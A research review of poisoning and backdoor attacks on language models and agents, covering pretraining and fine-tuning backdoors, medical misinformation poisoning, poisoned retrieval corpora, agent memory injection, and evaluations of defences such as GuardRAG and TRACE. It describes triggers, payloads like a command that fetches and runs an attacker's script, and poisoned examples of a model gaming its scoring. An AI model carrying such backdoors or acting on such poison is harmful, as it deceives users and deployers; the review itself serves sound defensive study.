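*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. It then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that writes shell commands, first by fine-tuning on example answers, then by training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

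The two triggers were a rare string of characters and an ordinary kind of file path that a user in the targeted organisation might well type. The table gives attack success for the 4-billion-weight model with the more effective of two poison designs, averaged over three training runs. "In 32 tries" is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the payload.

| After which stage | Ordinary path, single try | Ordinary path, in 32 tries | Rare string, in 32 tries | Standard test, no trigger |
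|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.8% | 30.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Example answers | 48.7% | 92.0% | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| Better and worse answers | 48.3% | 91.3% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.9% | 92.7% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

The backdoor looks weak straight after pretraining because the model hasn't yet learned the chat format the prompts use. In one of the three runs, attack success for the ordinary path was only 1.3% in 32 tries at that point. Even a developer who knew the trigger and tested the pretrained model with it might have concluded that the backdoor posed little risk. Clean fine-tuning then made the backdoor usable by teaching the model to act as an agent.

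Performance on clean inputs did not reveal the poisoning at any stage. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After reinforcement learning, they got the first word of a shell command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model, and matched the expected command exactly 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%. The smaller models showed the same pattern.

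This comparison could easily have missed a real loss of three or four points on the command test, though. There was only one unpoisoned run per size, and the test has 300 prompts, so a score near 65% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The comparison is still about as good as anyone could make in practice, since few developers would pretrain a second model just to check the first.

With the trigger removed from the rare-string tasks, the poisoned models still produced the payload in up to 0.06% of samples, while the clean models never did. At that rate, a tester would need about 5,000 samples of the right kind of task for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But an agent that fetches and runs a stranger's script is plainly doing something dangerous, so *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking an agent's commands before they run, which doesn't require knowing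 the trigger.

### Is the number really constant?

A poisoning rate of 0.1% here meant about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the number that worked for gibberish. With only 250 documents, attack success was zero in all five runs, across three model sizes. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-weight model produced the payload on 1.4% of rare-string prompts in 32 tries. So 250 documents is not a general threshold, and a payload that has to appear as a correct command, in a new format, after three more stages of training evidently needs more poisoned documents than gibberish does.

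The same runs also raise doubt that a fixed number of poisoned documents always produces the same result. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, attack success after reinforcement learning was 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-weight model and 0.8% for the 4-billion-weight one. The larger model had trained on more clean text, which may have diluted the poison and contributed to the difference. But much of the difference could be chance, because each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the 4-billion-weight model at the same poisoning rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

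Defenders can probably rely on the weaker conclusion that the amount of poison needed grows much more slowly than the corpus, if it grows at all. Estimating that amount for a particular payload would take several training runs at each size, which is expensive.

### False medical claims in a pretraining set

These backdoors all had a recognisable trigger and a payload that stands out. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied a kind of poisoning that is harder to notice, using articles that make false claims about medicine. The topic is the closest thing to a trigger, and the payload is a wrong answer that may sound reasonable.

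They mixed such articles into The Pile, a public collection of training text, and trained models with 1.3 and 4 billion weights. For the larger model, the lowest poisoning rate that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of the training tokens, or about 1,700 articles averaging 600 tokens each. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at this rate, but gives no figure for a clean model, so some of the 7% may be ordinary mistakes.

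The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, including general tests of language and common sense, three sets of medical questions, and two medical sections of a broad knowledge test. Medical exams can miss this kind of misinformation because they cover the whole of medicine, and few of their questions are likely to touch the particular claims that the poison changed.

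The models' small size may also have hidden some of the damage. Models this small probably score little better than chance on multiple-choice exams written for doctors, so they have little accuracy to lose. The two sections of the broad test have only 272 and 265 questions, so random variation alone would move those scores by two or three points. A similar result in a model that passes medical exams would be stronger evidence that exams miss this kind of poison. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparable result from editing facts in the weights of larger models. The edits left perplexity unchanged, but that attack needs access to the model and not just to its data.

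Alber and colleagues also tried three common ways to improve a model's answers. They told the model to follow the best medical evidence, added a relevant research abstract to the prompt, and fine-tuned the model on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful output. Their models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two methods might work better on a finished chatbot.

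### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in these pretraining experiments has 13 billion weights, and the largest agent has 4 billion. Frontier models are far larger. In the agent experiments, attack success rose steadily with model size. With the ordinary file path, it was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% in 32 tries for the three models, from smallest to largest. That trend is worrying, but it covers less than a sevenfold range of sizes, and the success rate can't rise much above 92.7%.

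Frontier developers also train their models differently. They often add a middle stage that gives more weight to high-quality text, and their later training is much longer and more varied. Either difference could remove a backdoor, or strengthen it as fine-tuning did here. Souly and colleagues didn't put any of their 72 models through realistic safety training, so they tested whether pretraining can create a backdoor but not whether users would ever encounter it.

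Another gap is in the measurements. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test in the agent study, every model scored close to chance, whether or not it was poisoned, so the similar scores can't rule out hidden damage. Frontier models score high on most such tests, so their scores have much further to fall. An attack that doesn't change small models' scores might conceivably lower a large model's by a visible point or two. It might also have no effect on the large model's scores, if larger models have more room to store the backdoor separately.

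Gibberish, sudden German and a fixed command are simple payloads that researchers can easily count and a user would notice at once. None of these experiments tested a more worrying kind of payload that requires judgement, such as inserting a security flaw that fits whatever program the agent is working on. Such a payload may take much more poison to teach, but it would also be harder to recognise in a log or a user complaint.

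### Fine-tuning: the count again, and a misleading comparison

Fine-tuning sets are small enough that researchers can vary the amount of clean data over a wide range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. In another experiment, with GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

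A formula they fitted to the GPT-3.5-turbo results implies that this hundredfold increase in dataset size raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five, though they warn that other formulas would fit about as well. The number also depended on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example adjusts the weights. Changing it moved the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, so no single figure is a safe limit.

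One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, refused every harmful request without the trigger and complied with 96% of those with it. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so a similar but wrong phrase set off the payload about one time in 14.

Its benchmark results show that a drop in score from the original model is not clear evidence of tampering, because fine-tuning without poison can lower the score even more. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, the original Llama model got 95% right, the poisoned model got 75%, and a model fine-tuned in the same way without poison got only 50%. The poisoned model also beat this clean model on two other benchmarks, by 13 and 11 points.

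Souly and colleagues suggest that both fine-tuned models had become less likely to answer with just the letter of the right option, and that the poisoned model did better because its training data was more varied. With 100 questions per benchmark, the 25-point gap on ARC-Easy is too large to be due to chance. An owner with a matched clean model would have preferred the poisoned one, while an owner comparing the poisoned model with the original would have blamed the poison for damage that fine-tuning caused.

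### The medical GPT-4o models

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a setup closer to how a hospital might use a model. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 summaries of real patient records for each of three tasks. The poisoned answers argued against COVID-19 vaccination, recommended a dangerous drug combination, or called for unnecessary scans.

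On 200 new patients, the poisoned vaccine model recommended vaccination in 20% of cases, compared with 99.5% for a model fine-tuned on clean answers. The poisoned drug model recommended the dangerous combination in 60% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the clean model. Yang and colleagues then tested the models on three standard sets of medical questions and concluded that poisoned and clean models perform at the same level.

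Their standard errors don't fully support this. The last column of the table shows each difference divided by its standard error, which combines the standard errors of the two scores. Values above 2 are unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison.

| Task and question set | Clean model (%) | Poisoned model (%) | Difference (points) | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, MedQA | 81.93 | 78.87 | −3.06 | 1.9 |
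| Vaccine, MedMCQA | 73.58 | 69.88 | −3.70 | 3.7 |
| Vaccine, PubMedQA | 64.30 | 62.30 | −2.00 | 0.9 |
| Drugs, MedQA | 80.83 | 80.20 | −0.63 | 0.4 |
| Drugs, MedMCQA | 73.06 | 71.72 | −1.34 | 1.4 |
| Drugs, PubMedQA | 67.70 | 61.20 | −6.50 | 3.1 |
| Scans, MedQA | 80.20 | 81.46 | +1.26 | 0.8 |
| Scans, MedMCQA | 72.36 | 72.70 | +0.34 | 0.4 |
| Scans, PubMedQA | 61.60 | 64.30 | +2.70 | 1.3 |

The vaccine model scored 69.88% on MedMCQA, well below the three clean models' range of 72.36% to 73.58%. Its scores also fell on the other two sets. Anyone who had trained a matched clean model would have seen that something was wrong, but would not have been able to tell what it was from the scores.

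The drug model's drop on PubMedQA is larger but less convincing as evidence of poisoning. The three clean models differ by 6.1 points on that set, so the choice of fine-tuning task seems to matter about as much as the poison. The scan model did slightly better than its clean counterpart on all three sets. Comparing each poisoned model with a matched clean one would therefore have exposed one of the three fairly clearly. But a hospital that bought only the finished vaccine model would have seen a score of about 70% and had no particular reason for concern.

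These models trained only on poisoned answers. When Yang and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the bad recommendations became less frequent. For some scans, they increased with the share of poisoned answers until it reached about 75%. This seems to conflict with the finding that 50 to 90 examples are enough, but the percentage probably mattered here because no trigger separated the clean answers from the poisoned ones. Both responded to the same kind of question and contradicted each other, so the model learned a mixture of the two. Asking the vaccine model about vaccination for a few dozen patients would also have exposed the poisoning immediately, but such a test would miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

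### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

If benchmarks miss the poison, a defender can check individual statements instead. Alber and colleagues built a screen for medical claims around a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts stored as pairs of concepts with a relationship between them. Theirs held 416,302 such facts. The screen works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple claims, such as "aspirin may treat hemorrhagic stroke".
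2. A smaller language model finds the closest matching concepts and relationship in the graph.
3. If the graph doesn't contain that combination, the screen flags the claim as possibly harmful.

The screen examines a model's output rather than its training data, so it works without knowledge of the poison or the trigger. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

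The second figure is less impressive than it looks. Together with the screen's overall accuracy of 78.1%, it implies that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 7% of a model's passages were harmful, roughly one flag in nine would be correct. A doctor couldn't check that many false alarms by hand, although a system could respond to a flag by looking for a second source. The screen will also flag true claims that are missing from the graph, and fields without such a database can't use the method.

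Screening by source takes less work. Alber and colleagues sorted the 22 parts of The Pile by whether a member of the public could have added misinformation when the collection was made. They judged seven vulnerable, including general web pages, code repositories and video subtitles. Most of the medical text came from research databases that they considered safe, but a significant amount came from the open web. They counted Wikipedia as safe because its editors watch it closely, but noted that vandalism of less popular articles may go unnoticed.

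### Datasets that are harmless only when separate

A developer who receives data from several suppliers might test each set before combining them, for example by fine-tuning a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Experiments by Clarke and colleagues show how this can fail. Their poisoned data consisted of 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer only in German. The requests for these lists all came from a user called Michael, and none of the lists contained any German words.

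A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 similar lists, which a model without those instructions had generated for users with other names or no name. Fine-tuned on both sets, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists alone produced German in at most 4% of answers.

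The effect also appeared with data other than number lists. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the scoring of its task under an instruction to do so. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. The rate was 15.7% when only a fifth of the examples were poisoned and the rest were the model's own normal answers. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed near the untrained level.

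The toy model behind their explanation is a regression with one feature for the task and one for the trigger. It predicts that the share of the payload that carries over to ordinary conversation is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q is 1 if the clean examples involve the same task as the poisoned ones and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the payload to the task and to the trigger. Linking it to the task is easier, so a is much smaller than c.

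Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%, because the model has linked German to the task of continuing number lists and so doesn't use it in conversation. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76%, because they rule out the task as the reason for the German, leaving only the name. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, L stays at 3%.

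The results for GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama, where extra clean data made little difference, are consistent with this. Those fine-tuning sets always contained ordinary examples without the trigger alongside the poisoned ones, so the models could already learn the rule from the contrast.

A developer should therefore run such tests on the final mixture. Even then, the test finds the backdoor only if someone tries the trigger, and here every prompt without the name Michael got a normal answer. Names, templates or instructions that occur in just one supplier's data are natural candidates to test, because a feature can act as a trigger in this way only if it appears in the poisoned examples and not in the clean ones. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing the data. They haven't tested this, but the German answers disappeared when they removed the names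 from all the examples.

The evidence comes from fine-tuning two small language models and one image classifier, mostly by training add-on weights instead of the whole model. Nobody has shown the effect in pretraining. One of the language models needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, even with plenty of clean data. The other learned it without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned examples, so separate tests would catch some large poisoned sets.

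Filters that read individual examples have a related weakness. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. A developer who suspects poison but can't find it in the data has to look for it in the trained model, by scanning the model's weights and internal activity or trying to recover the trigger.

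## Experiments on retrieval corpora

Poisoning a retrieval corpus doesn't change the model's weights, so scanning the model can't reveal it. The defender has to examine the documents, how the system retrieves them, or the answers it produces.

### How a poisoned passage reaches an answer

The usual name for looking up documents before answering is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It has four steps:

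1. An encoder, usually a small language model, turns each passage in the corpus into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns the question into an embedding too.
3. The retriever compares the question's embedding with those of the passages and picks the k most similar, often five.
4. The system puts those passages into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

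*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions for a poisoned passage to work. The passage has to be among the k passages that the retriever picks, and it has to change the model's answer once retrieved. For any question that doesn't retrieve the passage, the model's input is the same as it would be without the poison.

Suppose a company tests its system on 1,000 questions, and an attacker has targeted one of them. The other 999 answers stay the same, so accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.95 points, more than nine times the largest possible drop.

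Comparing individual answers would be more sensitive than comparing totals. If the company reran the test after each update to the corpus, a single changed answer could stand out. But this works only if the test includes the targeted question, the update changes few other answers, and the model answers the same input the same way each time. A system that searches the live web is unlikely to meet the last two conditions.

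### PoisonedRAG and later attacks

PoisonedRAG is the usual baseline for this kind of attack. Zou and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, with a corpus of 2,681,468 clean texts. They inserted five poisoned texts for each targeted question, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of those questions. The attacker had no access to the model or the retriever. Five texts are about 0.0002% of the corpus, but if the system retrieves five passages per question, all five can be poisoned.

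Later attacks needed even fewer poisoned texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question, and *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, also reports success with a single document.

How well these attacks work depends a lot on what else is in the corpus. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks on standard question sets in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, then repeated them after adding more passages that contained the correct answers. PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ fell from 62% to 11%. (The 62% is already well below the original 97%, perhaps because the answering model or the scoring differed.) The most resilient attack fell from 88% to 50%. Correct passages can displace poisoned ones from the top k results and contradict any that are still retrieved.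 A fact that appears once in a company's manuals is therefore probably easier to poison than one that many pages repeat.

The benchmark also tested seven defences. Methods that try to detect and remove poisoned passages had hardly any effect on most attacks. The best-performing method, which combined detection with other changes, gave only partial protection.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested three open-source agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. The test had 176 questions on 11 topics. They intercepted the search results and added text before the agents received them, so they never changed the real web. For each agent and topic, they added about 13 words promoting a made-up product or business to the result for one frequently retrieved page, such as a Reddit thread. The altered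 text reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, and 22% to 37% of all reports mentioned the product or business. No report mentioned it when the agent hadn't retrieved the altered page.

### Passage fluency

Some attacks search automatically for tokens that attract the retriever, which can leave strange strings that perplexity filters can catch. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Clean documents averaged 143. Machine-optimised poison reached 12,021 with one retriever but averaged only 113 with another. Two kinds of readable poison averaged 119 and 74 on NQ, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would keep them.

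Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested fluency filters on 300 user posts with poison added and 300 clean ones of similar length. GPT-2 perplexity had an AUROC of 0.675. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two models, scored 0.650, and a measure of how highly GPT-2 ranked each actual token scored 0.615. On all three measures, the poisoned text was more fluent than the ordinary posts.

The published AUROCs therefore seem to describe a filter that flags fluent text. The usual perplexity filter flags clumsy text instead, so it would remove clumsy posts by real people and keep the poison. Its AUROC on these posts would be about 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

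Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. The clean posts vary more in fluency than the poisoned ones, so many of the most fluent posts are clean. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, a reversed filter that flags 5% of clean posts would catch only about 3% of poisoned ones. A newer model might separate clean posts from poisoned ones better than GPT-2 does. The researchers also considered having a language model judge every retrieved post. They estimated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, but they didn't estimate how much poison it would catch.

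### Embeddings

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences, RAGPart and RAGMask, that target documents that match a question only because of a small part of their text. RAGPart splits each document into fragments and averages the embeddings of different combinations of them, which reduces the influence of text that strongly affects one fragment. It then retrieves the documents that come up most often across the combinations. RAGMask hides a few tokens at a time, deletes those whose absence sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question, and ranks the documents again.

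The table shows how often each of four retrievers found at least one relevant document on NQ, and how often it retrieved poison under the most successful of four attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Retriever | Relevant, no defence | Relevant, RAGPart | Relevant, RAGMask | Poison, no defence | Poison, RAGPart | Poison, RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78 | 54 | 69 | 91 | 6 | 8 |
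| ANCE | 55 | 18 | 35 | 79 | 3 | 8 |
| Multilingual E5 | 94 | 76 | 80 | 81 | 7 | 4 |
| GTE Large | 69 | 49 | 59 | 70 | 5 | 7 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues describe both defences as preserving performance on clean data, but RAGPart loses 18 to 37 percentage points here and RAGMask loses 9 to 20. Few owners would accept a system that finds a relevant document for 18% of questions instead of 55%. The model could still answer some of these questions from its training, so the loss in correct answers may be smaller.

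RAGMask's strictness is adjustable, and its two sets of columns also come from different settings. On a set of financial questions, a strict setting cut retrieval of poison from 95% to 7% and retrieval of relevant documents from 74% to 66%. A looser setting kept retrieval of relevant documents at 74% but still retrieved poison 49% of the time.

Neither defence protects against a false document that is on topic. "The capital of France is Berlin" is a good match for a question about the capital of France, because a retriever compares topics and doesn't check facts. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can solve this problem.

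Another approach compares the retrieved passages with each other. When several poisoned passages support the same false answer, they tend to form an unusually tight group rather than appear as outliers. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *GuardRAG* that poisoned passages were closer to each other than to clean ones in 896 of 900 cases.

GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and sorts the rest into clusters. It scores each cluster of three or more passages by multiplying its relevance to the question, the logarithm of its size plus one, and its compactness. It then deletes the highest-scoring cluster. Across three attacks and three question sets, it removed 87% to 100% of the poisoned passages and wrongly removed up to 10% of the clean ones. Average attack success ranged from 0.8% to 16.2%.

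Clean passages can form tight clusters too. With no poison in the corpus, GuardRAG removed 11.4% of the passages and the system answered 90% of questions correctly. When Jiao and colleagues added clean passages that paraphrased each other, GuardRAG removed 35.6% and accuracy fell to 72%. This is a problem because the benchmark results showed that having many correct passages protects a corpus.

### Disagreement among passages

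If one passage is poisoned and the others are honest, removing the poisoned one should change the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, use this as a test. Their system answers the question with all five passages, then answers it again five times, leaving out a different passage each time. Each passage gets the score

A = (1 − s) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH),

where s is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔH is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. The system discards the passage with the highest score and answers once more. RAGuard also trains the retriever to rank known kinds of poison lower.

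With 10% of the NQ examples poisoned, the attack succeeded 10.1% of the time against an ordinary retriever and 7.2% against the specially trained one. Adding the leave-one-out test reduced both figures to zero. This is limited evidence for the test, because the attack rarely worked even without a defence. No condition had more than 190 questions open to attack, and by the rule of three, zero successes in 190 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.6%. Even in a clean corpus, the system's retriever found the right passage for only 28% of questions.

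The answer also changes when the system removes the only honest passage that contains a crucial fact. The experiments showed some loss of good passages. With 30% poisoning, the trained retriever's top five included the right passage for 27.4% of questions, down from 31.8%. The test also requires generating about six times as much text.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness. If two poisoned passages make the same false claim, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test may flag neither. PoisonedRAG inserts five poisoned passages, and the researchers haven't yet tested RAGuard against it.

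Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov looked for disagreement in the finished reports by comparing each successfully poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. Average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for clean reports on different questions within a topic. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline, because we would expect those to be more alike anyway. Still, one added recommendation changes little of a long report, and a real defender would not have the clean version for comparison.

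### Influence of single tokens

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for words that push the model towards the same answer in several passages. Their method, TRACE, takes a fixed opening y, "Yes, the answer is:", and measures the influence of each token in a passage as

‖∇ log P(y | x)‖,

where x is the passage and the gradient is taken with respect to that token's embedding. A large value means that a small change to the token would noticeably change the probability of the opening. TRACE keeps the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. If a word or phrase recurs in at least four of the five retrieved passages, it becomes a candidate answer. TRACE then repeats the measurement with the candidate in place of the opening, and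 raises an alarm if influential words still recur in at least three passages.

At these settings it detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks, with a false-positive rate of 13%. In 81% of the attacks, it also identified at least part of the false answer, which would help someone investigating the alarm. Stricter settings lowered the false-positive rate to about 8% but also detected fewer attacks.

Like GuardRAG, TRACE can produce false positives when clean passages agree. Chen and colleagues put together 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer. Across three models, the false-positive rate on these sets was 39%. The exact figure is uncertain with so few questions, but a high rate is plausible because the method detects agreement regardless of whether the shared answer is true.

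If one question in 1,000 retrieved poison, a 13% false-positive rate would produce about 150 false alarms for each real detection. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE only as a first screen before a more careful check. TRACE also requires the model's gradients, so a company that accesses a model through an ordinary API can't run it on that model.

### Where a passage came from

A system can also filter passages by source rather than content. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight platforms of user-written content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, in one of their three agents. This stops any poison posted on those platforms, whatever its content. But about 17% of the pages this agent normally retrieves come from them, and nearly all of those pages are presumably clean, so as a detector the blocklist has a false-positive rate of about 17%.

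Blocking reduced the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2, but the reports' average score from an automated grader fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, but their measurements barely support this. They argue that the grader mostly rewards good writing and would not detect the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible for questions such as how to cancel a subscription. The blocklist also misses smaller forums and hacked websites, and real influence campaigns targeting web search can publish on their own sites.

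### Comparing the defences

The table summarises what each defence assumes about the poison and what it costs on clean data.

| Defence | What it assumes about the poison | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGPart | A small part of the text makes an off-topic document match | 18–37 points fewer questions with a relevant document (NQ) | False documents on the right topic |
| RAGMask | A few tokens make an off-topic document match | 9–20 points fewer (NQ) | False documents on the right topic |
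| GuardRAG | Three or more similar passages | 11% of clean passages lost, or 36% when they paraphrase each other | One or two poisoned passages |
| RAGuard | One passage changes the answer | Up to 4 points of retrieval; six times the generation | Coordinated passages, slanted opinions, hidden instructions, backdoor triggers |
| TRACE | Several passages push the same answer | 13% of clean questions flagged, or 39% when passages agree | Single poisoned documents |

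RAGuard's leave-one-out test is suited to a single poisoned passage, while GuardRAG and TRACE are suited to several poisoned passages that agree with each other. Running RAGuard with either of the other two might cover more attacks, but the combination would also make the mistakes of both.

Jiao and colleagues compared GuardRAG with three older defences on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, using GPT-4o and five poisoned passages. Attack success was 30% with no defence, 33% with RobustRAG, 46% with ReliabilityRAG, 87% with InstructRAG and 8% with GuardRAG. The older methods mostly try to judge which passages to trust, which is difficult when five of the ten candidates support the same false answer. These figures come from GuardRAG's developers, and an independent comparison could give different results.

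GuardRAG is also the only one of the five whose developers tested it against attackers who knew how it worked. Jiao and colleagues let one attacker choose passages using feedback from the defence. Against this attacker, GuardRAG removed only 72% of the poison, the attack succeeded 23% of the time, and accuracy on the targeted questions was 64%. The success rate was much lower than the 77% without a defence, but well above the 4% average for ordinary PoisonedRAG on the same question set.

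Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that poison designed to defeat RAGPart would be hard to make, but they didn't try to make any. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE only against PoisonedRAG, an attack that predates it, and Kumar and colleagues tested RAGuard on false passages that were generated by a language model and not designed to evade the defence. Attackers who knew about these defences would probably succeed more often than the attacks in the published tests did.

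## Experiments on agent memory

Other people write most of the documents in a retrieval corpus, but an agent writes its own memory, so a poisoned entry looks like something the agent learned from experience. By the time the entry does harm, the page or message it came from is usually no longer in the model's input.

### How an agent writes, condenses and recalls

An agent in *MemoryDojo* starts each session with a fresh input containing the user's request and the notes that the system retrieves for it. When the session ends, the system passes the request, the agent's messages, and the tool calls and their results to the memory software, which condenses them.

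*MemoryDojo* compares five such programs. Mem0 uses a language model to extract separate facts, while A-MEM keeps notes on each session and links related notes. Graphiti builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them. Letta has several levels of memory, including a core memory that supplies the same context across sessions. Memora stores extracted facts with links back to the original episodes.

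Some agents store worked examples instead. Each record pairs a past request with the steps the agent took. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the three to five most similar records, as a retrieval system picks passages from a document corpus, and imitates them.

Suppose an email says that the user wants copies of invoices sent to a certain address. In session 3 the agent reads the email and saves this as a preference. In session 40 the user asks for an invoice, and the agent sends a copy to that address. Someone who checks each session separately sees a harmless note about invoices in session 3 and an agent following what looks like the user's own wish in session 40.

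*MemoryDojo* measured this gap using poison tuned to each memory system. With Graphiti, the agent carried out the payload in 4.3% of the sessions in which it first read the poison, but it did so in at least one later session in 30.1% of runs. With Mem0, the figures were 9.7% and 39.8%. Later sessions outnumber the first one, which explains part of the difference, but a test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of the harm.

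### AgentPoison and MINJA as first published

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can write records directly into an agent's memory and get a trigger into the victim's requests. Requests with the trigger match the poisoned records, while other requests still match clean ones.

The researchers poisoned 20 of about 23,000 records for a driving agent, 4 of about 10,000 passages for a question-answering agent, and 2 of about 700 records for an agent that searches hospital databases. The poisoning rates were 0.09%, 0.04% and 0.29% respectively, so the hospital agent is an exception to the paper's summary, which gives a rate below 0.1%.

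The summary also gives an attack success rate above 80%, which seems to be the figure for retrieval. In 81.2% of triggered requests, every record the agent retrieved was poisoned. The agent chose the attacker's action in 59.4% of those cases, and 62.6% of all triggered requests ended in the intended effect, such as a collision. That last figure is higher than the other two imply. Some requests may have retrieved a mixture of poisoned and clean records, and some of the agents often failed without any attack; one version of the question-answering agent got only 47.5% of its questions right.

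Chen and colleagues reported an average loss of 0.74% in clean accuracy. Across their twelve combinations of agent, model and retriever, the change ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.3 points, so an owner would have struggled to distinguish the poison's effect from chance.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an attacker may not need write access to an agent's memory. Their attack, MINJA, only sends requests to an agent whose users all share one memory, and the agent stores the poisoned records itself. The trigger is a particular patient, drug or product, so the victim doesn't have to type an unusual phrase. In one test, a user who asks about one patient gets another patient's data.

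The agent produced the intended poisoned record for 98.2% of the attacker's requests, and the payload appeared for 76.8% of later requests that mentioned the trigger. But the attacker made about a quarter of the requests that filled the memory, so the poisoning rate was far higher than in AgentPoison. Adding clean records sometimes weakened the attack. When the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on patient ID numbers but stayed above 80% for drugs and shopping.

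Clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points on average in the hospital and shopping tests, but by 10 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Dong and colleagues think the MMLU drop happened because poisoned records displaced clean ones among the five that the agent imitates, leaving only about 3.2 clean. An attack that uses this much poison can therefore show up in ordinary scores. However, each of these MMLU tests had only ten questions, so one more wrong answer lowers the score by 10 points, and the owner of a single agent could easily attribute the drop to chance.

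The researchers also asked GPT-4o to flag the attacker's requests. When the instruction described the hospital attack, GPT-4o caught 261 of 270 requests in the hospital tests but none of the 225 in the shopping and exam tests. When the instruction was to flag anything risky, it caught 244 of the 270 and 82 of the 225, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests to one of the hospital databases. A real defender usually wouldn't know which attack to describe.

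### The 2026 remeasurement

In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) tested both attacks again, along with InjecMEM, which needs only one interaction with the agent. The memory held 1,000 made-up entries, such as reminders and user preferences. Gowda measured separately whether the system retrieved the poison and whether the agent then acted on it.

When the trigger was present, the system retrieved AgentPoison's entries every time. Earlier reproductions left out the trigger and got a retrieval rate of 25%, which made the attack look much weaker than it was.

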